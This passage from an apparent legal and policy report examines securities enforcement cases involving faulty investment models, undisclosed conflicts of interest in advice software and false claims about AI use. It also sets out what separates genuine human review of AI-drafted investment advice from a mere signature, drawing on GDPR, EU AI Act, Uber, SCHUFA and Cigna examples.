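### Models with faults that people missed or hid

The second group of cases involves investment models and far larger sums. The SEC's first big case of this kind was against AXA Rosenberg, a manager that picked shares by computer. In 2007, programmers made a mistake connecting two parts of its model. One part sent some risk figures as decimals and others as percentages, and the other did not convert them, so the model gave too little weight to some risks. An employee found the error in June 2009. A senior official told colleagues to keep quiet and not to fix it, and clients did not learn of it until April 2010.

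The SEC found that the error had cost clients about $217 million. In the 2011 settlement, the AXA Rosenberg companies agreed to repay that amount and to pay a $25 million penalty. Later that year the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. The people responsible for testing the code before the firm used it should have caught the error. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking procedures to make sure the model worked as intended, but the heaviest blame fell on the people who had found the error and concealed it.

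Transamerica's affiliate Aegon USA Investment Management ran funds and strategies on models that an inexperienced junior analyst had built alone, and nobody seems to have checked them properly. The models contained numerous errors, and when managers found out, they stopped using the models but did not tell investors. In 2018, four companies in the group agreed to pay about $97.6 million, including a $36.3 million penalty. The SEC also fined the former global chief investment officer $65,000 and the former director of new initiatives $25,000.

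Of the model cases, those two fines come closest to penalizing careless approval. Neither man had written the models, but both were senior people who let the firm present them to investors without making sure they worked. The comparison with an adviser is limited, because these men were responsible for the model itself, while an adviser is responsible for one client's use of it. An adviser can't be expected to find a bug in software he has never seen, but the person who chose that software for the firm can reasonably be asked how it was tested.

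Employees at Two Sigma, a large quantitative hedge fund manager in New York, could change settings in its trading models without anyone's approval. The SEC found that staff had recognised the problem by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. In the meantime, one researcher made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led some of the firm's funds to make trades they would not otherwise have made. In January 2025, two of the firm's companies agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, having already repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost money. The case also involved a separate breach concerning whistleblowers. Two Sigma's clients are mostly institutions, but any firm could have the same weakness, and changing a model after it has been tested can make the test worthless.

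### Thirteen firms that repeated somebody else's numbers

The F-Squared case is closer to the position of an adviser who accepts a tool's output. F-Squared Investments sold a strategy called AlphaSector, which used an algorithm to move money between exchange-traded funds. The company advertised a successful record going back to 2001 as the results of investing real money, but it had produced the record by applying the algorithm to past data. The calculation also mistakenly assumed trades a week before the algorithm would have signalled them, which inflated the results by about 350%. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing in 2014 and paid $35 million.

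Many other advisers had recommended AlphaSector and copied its performance record into their own marketing. In August 2016 the SEC fined 13 of them between $100,000 and $500,000 each, depending on the fees they had earned. They had not known that the figures were false, but they were at fault for repeating them without getting enough documents to back them up.

This case is the clearest warning for an adviser who sends a client the reasons in an AI draft. If he passes on a draft's statement that a fund has returned 9% a year with little risk, he is repeating a performance claim, and his belief in the software may protect him no better than the 13 firms' belief in F-Squared protected them. But the SEC charged the firms, not the individuals who advised clients, and it did so largely under its advertising rules, which do not require an adviser to redo anyone's analysis. A fund's own documents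 would normally be enough to support a statement about its returns.

### Robo-advisers that did not do what they said

In December 2018 the SEC brought its first cases against robo-advisers, and both concerned statements to clients. Wealthfront offered tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells investments that have fallen in value so the client can deduct the loss, then buys similar ones. If the client buys substantially the same investment within 30 days before or after the sale, this is a wash sale and she loses the deduction. Wealthfront told clients it would monitor their accounts for wash sales, but for more than three years it did not. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts that used the service. The firm paid $250,000, partly for unrelated marketing breaches.

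Hedgeable, a much smaller robo-adviser, paid $80,000 over a published comparison of its clients' returns with those of two competitors, not over its software. The comparison included fewer than 4% of Hedgeable's client accounts, and those accounts had done better than average.

Betterment settled its case with the SEC in April 2023. Its software had checked accounts for tax losses every day, but Betterment switched some clients to every other day without telling them. Two programming errors also stopped the software from harvesting losses for some clients. The SEC found that these and similar problems affected more than 25,000 accounts and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits between 2016 and 2019. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, to be distributed to the affected clients.

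In the Wealthfront and Betterment cases, each firm's staff should have compared what the software did with what the firm had told clients. Having a licensed person approve each trade would probably not have helped. When Betterment's software skipped a tax loss, it proposed no trade, so a reviewer would have had nothing to check. The error at AXA Rosenberg was also hard to see in any single portfolio, because each one looked reasonable. Faults like these show up in tests across many accounts.

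In Rosa's case, by contrast, testing thousands of files would not have revealed the phone call, because nobody had typed it in. A firm therefore can't answer a charge like the one in *Western* by showing that it tests its model every quarter, or one like Betterment's by showing that an adviser approves every draft.

### Is there a case about approving AI-drafted advice?

None of these cases concerned a person who approved advice that AI had drafted. It is uncertain whether any regulator, court or arbitrator had dealt with such a case by December 2026. The best-known cases that mention AI and investment advisers concern firms that made false claims about their use of AI.

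Even if there is no such case, that would be weak evidence that the practice is lawful, because these cases take years. IBN's supervisor approved the first of the sales in January 2019 and settled in January 2025. FINRA's panel ruled on Cacace nearly six years after he left his job. The lawsuit against Western came sooner, but still 14 months after the last sales. Most advisers have taken up AI only recently, so approvals made in 2025 and 2026 may not appear in published cases until the end of the decade.

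A case could also exist but be hard to recognise. A settlement over careless approvals might describe the client, the product and the missing analysis without mentioning that software drafted the recommendation, because the breach is the same either way. Customers with claims against brokers usually have to go to FINRA arbitration, where arbitrators normally give no reasons unless both sides ask for them. Reg BI gives customers no new right to sue, so a client's claim would usually rest on other grounds, such as negligence, and might never address whether approval without review meets the best-interest duty.

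An adviser who approves an unsuitable, illiquid product for a retired client despite warning signs in the file is in much the same position as the brokers at Western and the supervisor at IBN, and the use of AI would probably not excuse him. There is no close precedent for a case against an adviser who approves sound advice without reading it, so the SEC would have to rely on the wording of the rule or on a false record of review.

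### How likely the SEC is to bring one

The number of enforcement actions the SEC files each year has fallen by 40% in two years, from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in fiscal 2025 and 348 in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30 (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026; SEC, 2026). Of the 348, 235 were new cases and 113 were follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people after an earlier conviction, injunction or order (SEC, 2026). Courts and the agency ordered $1.095 billion in payments in fiscal 2026, including $343 million in penalties, and the SEC returned about $731 million to investors, nearly three times as much as the year before.

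The SEC closed 1,095 matters without bringing a case in fiscal 2025, more than twice the number of actions it filed, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). The agency had not previously disclosed this figure.

The SEC says it now chooses cases by how serious the misconduct is and how much it harms investors, and it lists fraud, market manipulation and insider trading among its main concerns. Approving good advice without reading it, which costs the client nothing, falls well outside those concerns. Other priorities suggest that the agency might still pursue such a case. It charged at least one individual in two thirds of its new cases in fiscal 2026, and its new working group on retail fraud covers misconduct by broker-dealers. WilmerHale's lawyers note that the SEC is still bringing Reg BI cases and that its enforcement director,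 David Woodcock, has named abuses of investor trust as a priority. They also report that the agency's leaders regard the past year as a starting point.

An empty review would be most likely to attract the SEC's attention if it had cost older clients a lot of money and the firm had told them that a professional checked every recommendation, because the case would combine individual accountability, harm to retail investors and a misleading statement. Empty reviews may also become easier to find. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, which uses AI, to spot anomalies earlier, and software can quickly sort through an approval log with thousands of timestamps.

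The first case against a broker is more likely to come from FINRA than from the SEC. FINRA already punishes supervisors who approve without assessing, even over sums the SEC might not pursue. In a note on the Western settlements, the law firm Greenberg Traurig counted more than 40 FINRA enforcement actions since 2023. Someone who works only as an investment adviser faces less risk of enforcement, because FINRA has no jurisdiction over them and the SEC oversees far more firms than it can pursue.

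## Conflicts of interest inside the tool and what the client is told

The best-interest duty includes a duty of care, which concerns whether the adviser did the work, and a duty of loyalty, which bars him and his firm from putting their own interests ahead of Rosa's. An adviser who approves drafts unread can breach the duty of loyalty without any selfish motive, because the software's settings, which he has never seen, may favor him or his firm.

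### The newsletter that bought first

The leading authority is the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *S. E. C. v. Capital Gains Bureau*. Capital Gains Research Bureau, an investment adviser, mailed a monthly newsletter to about 5,000 paying subscribers. It bought shares for itself, recommended them as long-term investments, and sold the shares at a profit when the price rose. The SEC sought an injunction requiring the firm to disclose this practice, known as scalping. The lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to injure its clients or that they had lost money.

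The Supreme Court reversed and held that the SEC had to show neither. It cited an SEC study from before the Advisers Act, in which one leading adviser said he "would put the emphasis" on subconscious motives. Someone who stands to gain from a recommendation can talk himself into believing it. The firm argued that it had honestly believed its advice was sound. The Court answered that the practice itself was the problem, because the Act was "directed not only at dishonor, but also at conduct that tempts dishonor". It said clients had to be able to judge whether their adviser was serving "two masters".

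Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an investment adviser must remove or disclose any conflict that might incline it "consciously or unconsciously" to give advice that is not disinterested. Reg BI defines a conflict of interest in nearly the same words.

The firm that chose the software's settings can have conscious or unconscious motives, though the software itself has none. A ranking formula that counts the firm's revenue biases the advice as surely as a commission would. But *Capital Gains* doesn't quite cover Rosa's adviser. The newsletter's owners knew what they were buying and selling, even if they didn't notice the effect on their judgement, whereas a salaried adviser who approves a draft may not know that anyone gains from it. His firm does know, and the question for him is whether he should have found out.

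### What Reg BI adds for brokers

Reg BI requires a broker to disclose in writing, at or before the time of a recommendation, all material facts about the customer relationship and about conflicts associated with the recommendation. Facts about the relationship include fees, services and any material limits on what the broker may recommend. The SEC's 2019 release generally lets a representative rely on the firm's disclosure documents, but he must disclose what they leave out if he knows or should know of the omission.

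Under the conflict obligation, the firm must have and enforce written policies for dealing with conflicts. It must identify every conflict associated with its recommendations and either disclose or eliminate it. The firm must reduce incentives that tempt an individual representative to put himself or the firm first, such as a higher commission on certain funds, because disclosing them is not enough. If it limits which products can be recommended, it must disclose the limits and keep them from leading to recommendations that favour the firm. It must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period.

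This scheme does not fit AI tools well. Suppose a firm used to pay its representatives extra for selling private credit, an incentive it had to curb. It now pays them a salary and uses a tool to rank the funds, partly by how much each one pays the firm. Only the firm's incentive remains, and on a literal reading of the conflict obligation the firm may only need to disclose it. The care obligation still forbids a recommendation that puts the firm's interest first, but nobody will check for this if the adviser assumes that the tool is neutral and the people who configured it assume that the adviser makes the decision.

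### How a payment gets into a recommendation

The simplest conflict arises when the tool counts the firm's revenue in ranking products. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a proposed rule the agency later dropped, gives the example of a program that puts extra weight on funds that the firm runs or that share revenue with it.

Other measures can act as proxies for revenue. A tool built to maximise trading will favour the firm wherever the firm earns money on trades. A tool that predicts which proposals clients will accept may be trained on past sales from years when representatives earned commissions and sold accordingly, and so reproduce the effects of those incentives after the firm has abolished them. The SEC also describes how bias can arise unintentionally. If the data contain last year's higher costs for rivals' funds and this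 year's lower costs for the firm's own, the tool will favour the firm's funds. Some models also drift, and a small bias can grow over time.

The range of products a tool can choose from matters at least as much as how it ranks them. A tool can rank products without bias even when the firm picked those products for what they pay the firm. If the range includes no Treasury bills, Rosa's adviser will never see one in a draft, however well the tool accounts for her need for $80,000 next year.

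The software vendor, rather than the firm, may have the conflict of interest. A fund company could pay a vendor for a better place in software that hundreds of advisory firms use. Something similar has happened in medicine. In 2020 Practice Fusion, which supplied medical-records software to doctors' practices, agreed to pay $145 million to settle federal criminal and civil investigations. Although licensed doctors still signed every prescription, Practice Fusion had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid maker and let it influence an on-screen alert about treating pain.

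Reading a draft slowly would expose almost none of this, because a biased recommendation can look sensible by itself. An attentive adviser might still notice that 45 of the 60 drafts in his queue move money into funds that pay the firm. A/B testing, which the SEC suggested, is a better check. The firm runs the same cases with and without the suspect factor. Suppose the tool recommends the private-credit fund to 140 of 1,000 clients with the payment data and to 60 without it. The payment then determined the advice for at least 80 clients. The test would miss bias from the menu or from anything the model learned from old sales, because removing the payment data changes neither.

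### Schwab's free portfolios

The best worked example is a simple product that involves no language model. Charles Schwab launched the robo-adviser Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in 2015 and advertised it as having neither advisory nor hidden fees. Unlike most competitors, it charged no advisory fee, but it required clients to hold pre-set amounts of cash, as Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022) explains. Those amounts ranged from 6% to 29.4% of a client's assets, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022).

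The cash went to Schwab's affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid the clients. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a client has $100,000 in the service, 15% of it in cash, and the bank keeps two percentage points on that cash. The bank makes $300 a year, the same as a 0.3% advisory fee. The client sees no fee, but she may give up more than $300 if the cash would have done better in bonds or shares.

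Schwab told clients that it set the cash level through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports, however, that the company's own data showed the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk under most market conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports the SEC's view that Schwab had set the level for business reasons and to make up for not charging a fee. Three Schwab subsidiaries settled in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings, and paid about $52 million in profits and interest plus a $135 million penalty.

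Six days before the settlement, a federal judge in California had dismissed a class action in which clients claimed that the same product breached Schwab's fiduciary duty, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022). The Advisers Act gives clients very limited rights to sue, so a conflict of this kind may go unchallenged if the SEC doesn't act.

The SEC's case was about what Schwab said, and the agency did not find the portfolios unsuitable. Many clients may have done better than they would have with a rival that charged a fee. Had Schwab written "we charge no fee because our bank earns money on your cash", most of the case would have disappeared, though perhaps not all. Under the 2019 interpretation, disclosure and consent stop a conflict from being a breach in itself but don't satisfy the duty to act in the client's best interest. A firm that expects from its own analysis that clients will earn less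 for the same risk still has to explain why the advice is good for them.

A licensed person approving each portfolio would have seen 15% in cash, which looks prudent. He would have caught the conflict only if he had asked why it was 15% and not 5%, and someone had given him the real answer. Rosa's tool does the reverse of Schwab's and moves her money out of cash, so the direction of the advice doesn't reveal the conflict, which depends on which choice pays the firm.

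### The rule that the SEC proposed and dropped

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the technology firms use with investors. It would have required firms to examine that technology for conflicts, test it before launch and periodically afterwards, and keep records. A conflict would have existed if the technology took the firm's interest into account to any degree. If the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, which Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* identified as the main departure from the traditional approach.

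The proposal would have covered Rosa's draft, since one of the SEC's examples is a broker who emails a client a software-generated recommendation. To neutralise a conflict, a firm could give extra weight to factors that favour the client, such as cost, until the payment no longer changed the result. It could also have staff trained on the nature of the conflict operate the tool and pass on only what they judged to be free of it.

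That second option is a fair description of useful review. The reviewer has to know what the conflict is and decide whether it has affected this particular draft, and Rosa's adviser did neither. The SEC also thought a tool might generally need less scrutiny if trained staff fully considered its ideas before any reached an investor. A firm that tests less for this reason while its advisers rubber-stamp the drafts is relying on review that doesn't happen, and it would be better off testing the tool fully and having no reviewer.

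The proposal passed by three votes to two, according to ICI, the trade association for investment funds, which called it broad. Commissioner Mark Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals re*, refused to support it and called it "breathtakingly broad". He pointed out that its definition covered spreadsheets and perhaps pocket calculators, and that firms would have to document why a calculator had no conflicts. He also thought the rule unnecessary because Reg BI and the 2019 interpretation already dealt with conflicts. The Insured Retirement Institute, which represents companies that sell annuities and other retirement products, said the rule might discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

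The objection about scope was a good one, because a rule that treats an index-fund spreadsheet and a self-adjusting recommendation engine alike will produce a lot of paperwork about spreadsheets. That was a reason to narrow the rule to tools that recommend products. Uyeda himself said the SEC should have narrowed it to whatever gap it saw in the existing rules.

The SEC withdrew its proposed rule on predictive data analytics as of June 17, 2025, along with 13 other proposals. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the Commission said that it does not intend to issue a final rule and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

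Firms should be careful about reading the withdrawal as permission. Uyeda argued that existing law already covers conflicts in recommendations. If he is right, a tool that steers Rosa into a fund because the fund pays the firm already breaks the rules. But the withdrawal dropped the testing requirement, and without testing, neither the firm nor the SEC may ever find out that the tool does this.

### Agreeing to advice that no person reviews

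Now that the proposal is gone, conflicts are handled mainly through disclosure, and the 2019 interpretation sets demanding standards for it. An investment adviser must describe a conflict specifically enough for the client to understand it and then accept or reject it. Writing that the firm "may" receive payments is inadequate if it does receive them. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to a retail client, the firm must eliminate it or reduce it until the firm can explain it. Few firms could describe in a paragraph how a model with thousands of inputs weighs their revenue, so by the SEC's reasoning many would do better to remove revenue from the model.

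A client can agree to a narrower service, as clients of robo-advisers do, but she can't waive the adviser's duty to act in her best interest, just as a broker's customer can't waive Reg BI. The SEC also rejects blanket waivers of all conflicts of interest and waivers of any specific obligation under the Advisers Act, however sophisticated the client is.

Telling a client that no person reviews the advice could either describe the service or amount to a waiver of the firm's duty, depending on the wording. "Our software chooses your portfolio from these twelve funds, using only the answers you give on this form, and no person checks the result" describes a service. The client knows what she is buying, and the firm is still responsible for the quality of the service. "You accept that the software may make unsuitable recommendations" would excuse the firm from giving suitable advice, which a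 disclosure can't do. A clause limiting liability probably wouldn't help either, because the SEC sees few if any circumstances in which a retail contract may purport to free an adviser from claims that the client has no power to waive.

Consent need not be in writing. A client may consent by staying with the firm after it has told her the facts, and the firm doesn't have to establish that she understood them. But it can't rely on her consent if it knew or should have known that she didn't understand. That would be a real difficulty for a firm that promised personal judgement for ten years and then announced, on page 14 of an updated brochure, that software now decides. A 68-year-old client who keeps phoning her adviser with news about her plans plainly believes that he still uses his own judgement.

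### False claims about machines and about people

The most troubling case is a firm that lets software make the decisions but tells clients that a person makes them, without asking for their consent. The SEC has so far brought its cases over the opposite misstatement, against firms that claimed to use more AI than they did.

The SEC brought its first two cases over false claims about AI in March 2024. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had said for years that it fed its clients' data into AI that predicted which companies were about to succeed. It had no such capability. Global Predictions, of San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts", and the SEC found both claims false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. The SEC also objected to a clause in Global Predictions' client contract that limited the firm's liability.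 In October 2024 Rimar Capital, its chief executive and a board member settled similar charges over a supposedly AI-driven trading platform, and the two men paid a combined $310,000 in penalties.

Two later cases, neither about investment advice, deal more directly with whether people or AI did the work. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, although people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors overseas were doing it by hand.

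The law has no reason to treat a false claim of human review more leniently than a false claim of AI use. Section 206(2) covers negligent falsehoods. The SEC's marketing rule for investment advisers bars advertisements that contain untrue statements of material fact, or material claims that the firm has no reasonable basis to think it could substantiate if the SEC asked. A firm that advertises personal review therefore needs evidence of it, and an approval log shows only that someone approved the recommendation, not that they reviewed it. The claim is clearly material when clients pay 1% for an adviser and could get the software alone for a quarter of that.

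Firms would have better defences than Delphia had, though. Delphia either had the technology or didn't, and the answer was the same for every client. Review varies by adviser and by draft, and people can disagree about what counts as a review. A firm could argue that 90 seconds is enough, or that it required proper reviews and one adviser disobeyed. The first argument might well work for simple drafts. The second would be weak if the firm had set the size of the queue, because a firm that expects 60 approvals in a morning ought to know roughly how carefully the drafts are being reviewed. The SEC would probably want a case in which review was obviously impossible, or one with emails in which managers joked about it.

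Vaguer wording gives firms some protection, but less than they may hope. The SEC's objection to "may" concerns disclosures of conflicts, but the same reasoning applies easily to disclosures about review. Telling clients "Your adviser may review recommendations" is misleading if he never does.

### Rosa's fund and Rosa's brochure

Suppose the manager of the private-credit fund pays Rosa's firm 0.8% a year on whatever its clients invest, and the firm earns 0.1% a year on her deposits. Her $200,000 earns the firm $200 a year on deposit and would earn it $1,600 a year in the fund. Over the five-year lock-up, the firm would earn $7,000 more if she switched. Her adviser is salaried and gets none of it. The firm's brochure says "your adviser reviews every recommendation".

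The firm has a conflict whether or not the tool has data on the payment. Under *Capital Gains* and the 2019 interpretation, the test is whether an interest might bias the advice, and $7,000 might. If the ranking counts the payment, the firm also has a worse problem, because it would struggle to show that it didn't put its own interest first. A brochure statement that the firm "may receive compensation from certain product sponsors" would cure neither problem, because the firm does receive it and Rosa wouldn't know how much or for what.

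Suppose the firm improves its disclosure and tells Rosa plainly that it earns eight times as much from the fund as from her deposits, and she goes ahead. Ordinarily that would be informed consent to the conflict. But she has also read the false statement that her adviser reviews every recommendation, so she may reasonably think the payment doesn't matter much because a person who knows her has found the advice sound. Arguably, she never gave informed consent, because she accepted the conflict believing that her adviser's review would protect her.

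The adviser did not know about the payment. If he is a broker's representative, that may protect him under the disclosure obligation, as long as he had no reason to doubt the firm's documents. The care obligation still required him to have grounds for believing that the recommendation didn't put the firm first. But he knows that the brochure's sentence about review was untrue when it reached Rosa, while managers may only suspect that advisers skim and examiners may only infer it from the log.

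## What separates genuine review from a signature

Rosa's brochure says that "your adviser reviews every recommendation". That is false only if a 90-second glance doesn't count as a review, and US securities law doesn't define the term. The vagueness benefits software vendors. In *4 questions to help advisors avoid AI tools with risky embedded flaws*, the columnist Rachel Schwab (2026) writes that AI providers use "human in the loop" as a "verbal safety net".

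Other areas of law are more precise, because a company's obligations can depend on whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The ban doesn't apply when a person makes the decision, so EU regulators had to define what counts as human involvement. Under their guidelines, a company can't avoid the ban by fabricating that involvement. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the 2017 draft, the reviewer was also expected to assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned adds, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated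 Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.

As a working definition, a review of investment advice is genuine if the reviewer could have disagreed with the tool and changed its recommendation. This requires authority to reject the draft, competence to judge it, information the tool lacked, enough time, and independence from targets that penalize rejection. Any one of these can be missing while the others are present, and the harm depends on which is missing. Even a reviewer who has all five may approve a draft without examining it.

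### Authority to refuse

Suppose a junior colleague checks drafts before they go out. He knows the products and the clients, and he has plenty of time. He can only approve a draft or escalate it to a manager, who releases every draft he escalates. He remembers Rosa's call about the $80,000 and escalates her draft, but the manager releases it.

The adviser formed a judgement, so he hasn't rubber-stamped anything, but his review doesn't protect Rosa. If he gives up and starts approving drafts he thinks are wrong, his legal position is worse than a careless colleague's, because he knows what is wrong with the advice.

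Most licensed advisers can reject a draft recommendation, at least on paper, but whether the rejection holds is a better sign of real authority. If the same draft is back in the queue the next morning, the adviser can do little more than delay it.

### Competence for this particular draft

Suppose another adviser remembers Rosa's $80,000, can refuse any draft and spends half an hour on hers. The draft recommends a fund that offers to buy back 5% of its shares every quarter. The 5% applies to the whole fund, so if investors ask to sell more than that, each of them gets only part of the money they asked for. The adviser mistakenly thinks the offer means Rosa can withdraw whenever she likes, and he approves the draft.

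This review has some value, because he would have noticed a wrong age or a missing liquidity need. But it doesn't meaningfully address the question that matters most for Rosa, and it fails the care obligation. His licence doesn't settle whether he is competent, since he may review index fund trades very well and private credit hardly at all.

### Information that the tool lacked

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether people at Uber had really taken part in cutting off four drivers for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and two members of a specialised team had to agree on each case. The team's protocols required them to look at facts beyond those the software supplied. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court had accepted this as "meaningful human intervention".

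The appeal court disagreed about three of the drivers. WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023* reports that Uber had no contact with them and didn't show what its team in Kraków had contributed. The court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team talked to a blocked driver before deciding. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the finding that the checks were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, explains that the remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible enough for the court.

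On paper, all four drivers went through the same review, by people with the same authority. The interview gave Uber's staff a chance to learn something the software didn't have, and it gave the court evidence that somebody had done some work. But an interview is an imperfect sign of review. Rosa's adviser had spoken to her too, and a log of that call might look like good evidence, even though the call played no part in the adviser's decision. The driver's interview took place before Uber made its decision.

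This condition can fail by itself. Suppose a colleague covers for Rosa's adviser during his holiday, spends 20 minutes on her file and the fund's documents, and approves the tool's recommendation. He would have caught a misstated fee or a fund riskier than her stated tolerance, but he can't catch a mistake in the file, because he and the tool both work from it. That may be good enough for a small trade between index funds, but he should phone her before approving a five-year lock-up.

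### Time

The best-documented example of reviewers without time to review comes from US health insurance. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal records that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed.

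These reviewers were qualified doctors with the power to approve payment, and the patients' files existed. But nobody can open a file in 1.2 seconds, let alone read it, so the doctors could not have genuinely reviewed the claims. One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency.

Cigna denies that it used the system to reject claims without review. A defender of such a system could also argue that someone exercised judgement earlier, in deciding which diagnoses justify which tests. That can be a good argument, and a robo-adviser firm can make it too, but it doesn't explain why the patient received a letter signed by a doctor.

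Rosa's adviser averaged 90 seconds per review, which may be enough for someone who already knows the fund and the client. Review time can therefore prove that a review was empty if it was too short for anyone to do the work, but it can't prove that a review was genuine.

### Targets that punish refusal

Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe how Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years, read studies and medical records before deciding cases. She cleared fewer cases than many of her peers, but she also found mistakes in the files that nurses sent her. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and the claim would almost certainly have failed if Day hadn't corrected it. In late 2020, she says, her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job.

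Healthcare Uncovered's *Death panels abroad, Cigna whistleblower* reports that a Cigna dashboard from early 2022 listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and four and a half for a decision on hospital discharge. Day, the whistleblower, says that speed affected raises and bonuses. Cigna replied that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*.

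If Day's account is right, her own reviews were genuine throughout, so a reviewer can do real reviews under a target, though the target makes careful reviewing hard to keep up. She says that some colleagues refused requests quickly to keep pace. A firm with such targets may still employ some excellent reviewers, but they probably rank low against those targets.

Cigna's doctors could decide fastest by denying a claim, whereas an adviser can decide fastest by approving a draft, because refusing one means giving a reason and finding an alternative. Suppose his firm gives him 20 minutes per draft but pays a bonus only if at least 95% of drafts go out unchanged. In a queue of 60, he can refuse at most three and still earn the bonus. He may review the first few drafts honestly and become much less critical after the third refusal. Reg BI's requirement that firms curb their representatives' incentives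 fits this case.

### When the machine's answer nearly always stands

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has taken a different approach, looking at outcomes and ignoring how the reviewer worked. A loan applicant was refused credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a negative report on her. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA explained the method in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets and said lenders made the actual decisions.

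In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The judges reasoned that if the law treated the score as mere preparation, companies could get around Article 22 of the GDPR, and the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the bank generally doesn't know how the score works. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. A bank that treated the same score as one consideration among many might fall outside the ruling.

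By this reasoning, if advisers send out 990 of every 1,000 drafts unchanged, the tool is making the decisions. That standard is harsh on individual reviewers, because a careful adviser with an excellent tool would also leave nearly every draft unchanged. The judges didn't examine what bank staff did with the applications. Their ruling is more useful for deciding who is responsible for a tool. It put obligations on the company that produced the score, whereas a US software vendor normally has no obligations to Rosa.

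Under EU law, people can explicitly consent to automated decisions, as Rosa could with a robo-adviser, but they keep the right to have a human step in and to contest the result.

### Building the tool so that someone can oversee it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces without checking it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It covers overseers' time and targets only if "support" includes them.

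The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists by name. The list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice, so it would not cover Rosa's adviser even in Europe.

Complying with these articles may not show that a person really made the decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, after the SCHUFA ruling, a company could comply with them and still make what the GDPR counts as an automated decision. It adds that outsiders can almost never prove that a human made a decision.

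British law uses a similar phrase, "meaningful human involvement", which *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) criticises as vague. A company could send a person the cases its software flags as uncertain and rubber-stamp the rest. If the person's involvement is perfunctory, the arrangement becomes "a compliance device rather than a real safeguard". The paper recommends active, recorded human review for legally significant uses.

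### Insurers' doctors in court and in state law

Cigna customers sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. In a 2025 filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they say that its doctors used a program called PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denies that the company's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated ERISA, the statute applied in the pension cases on relying on experts.

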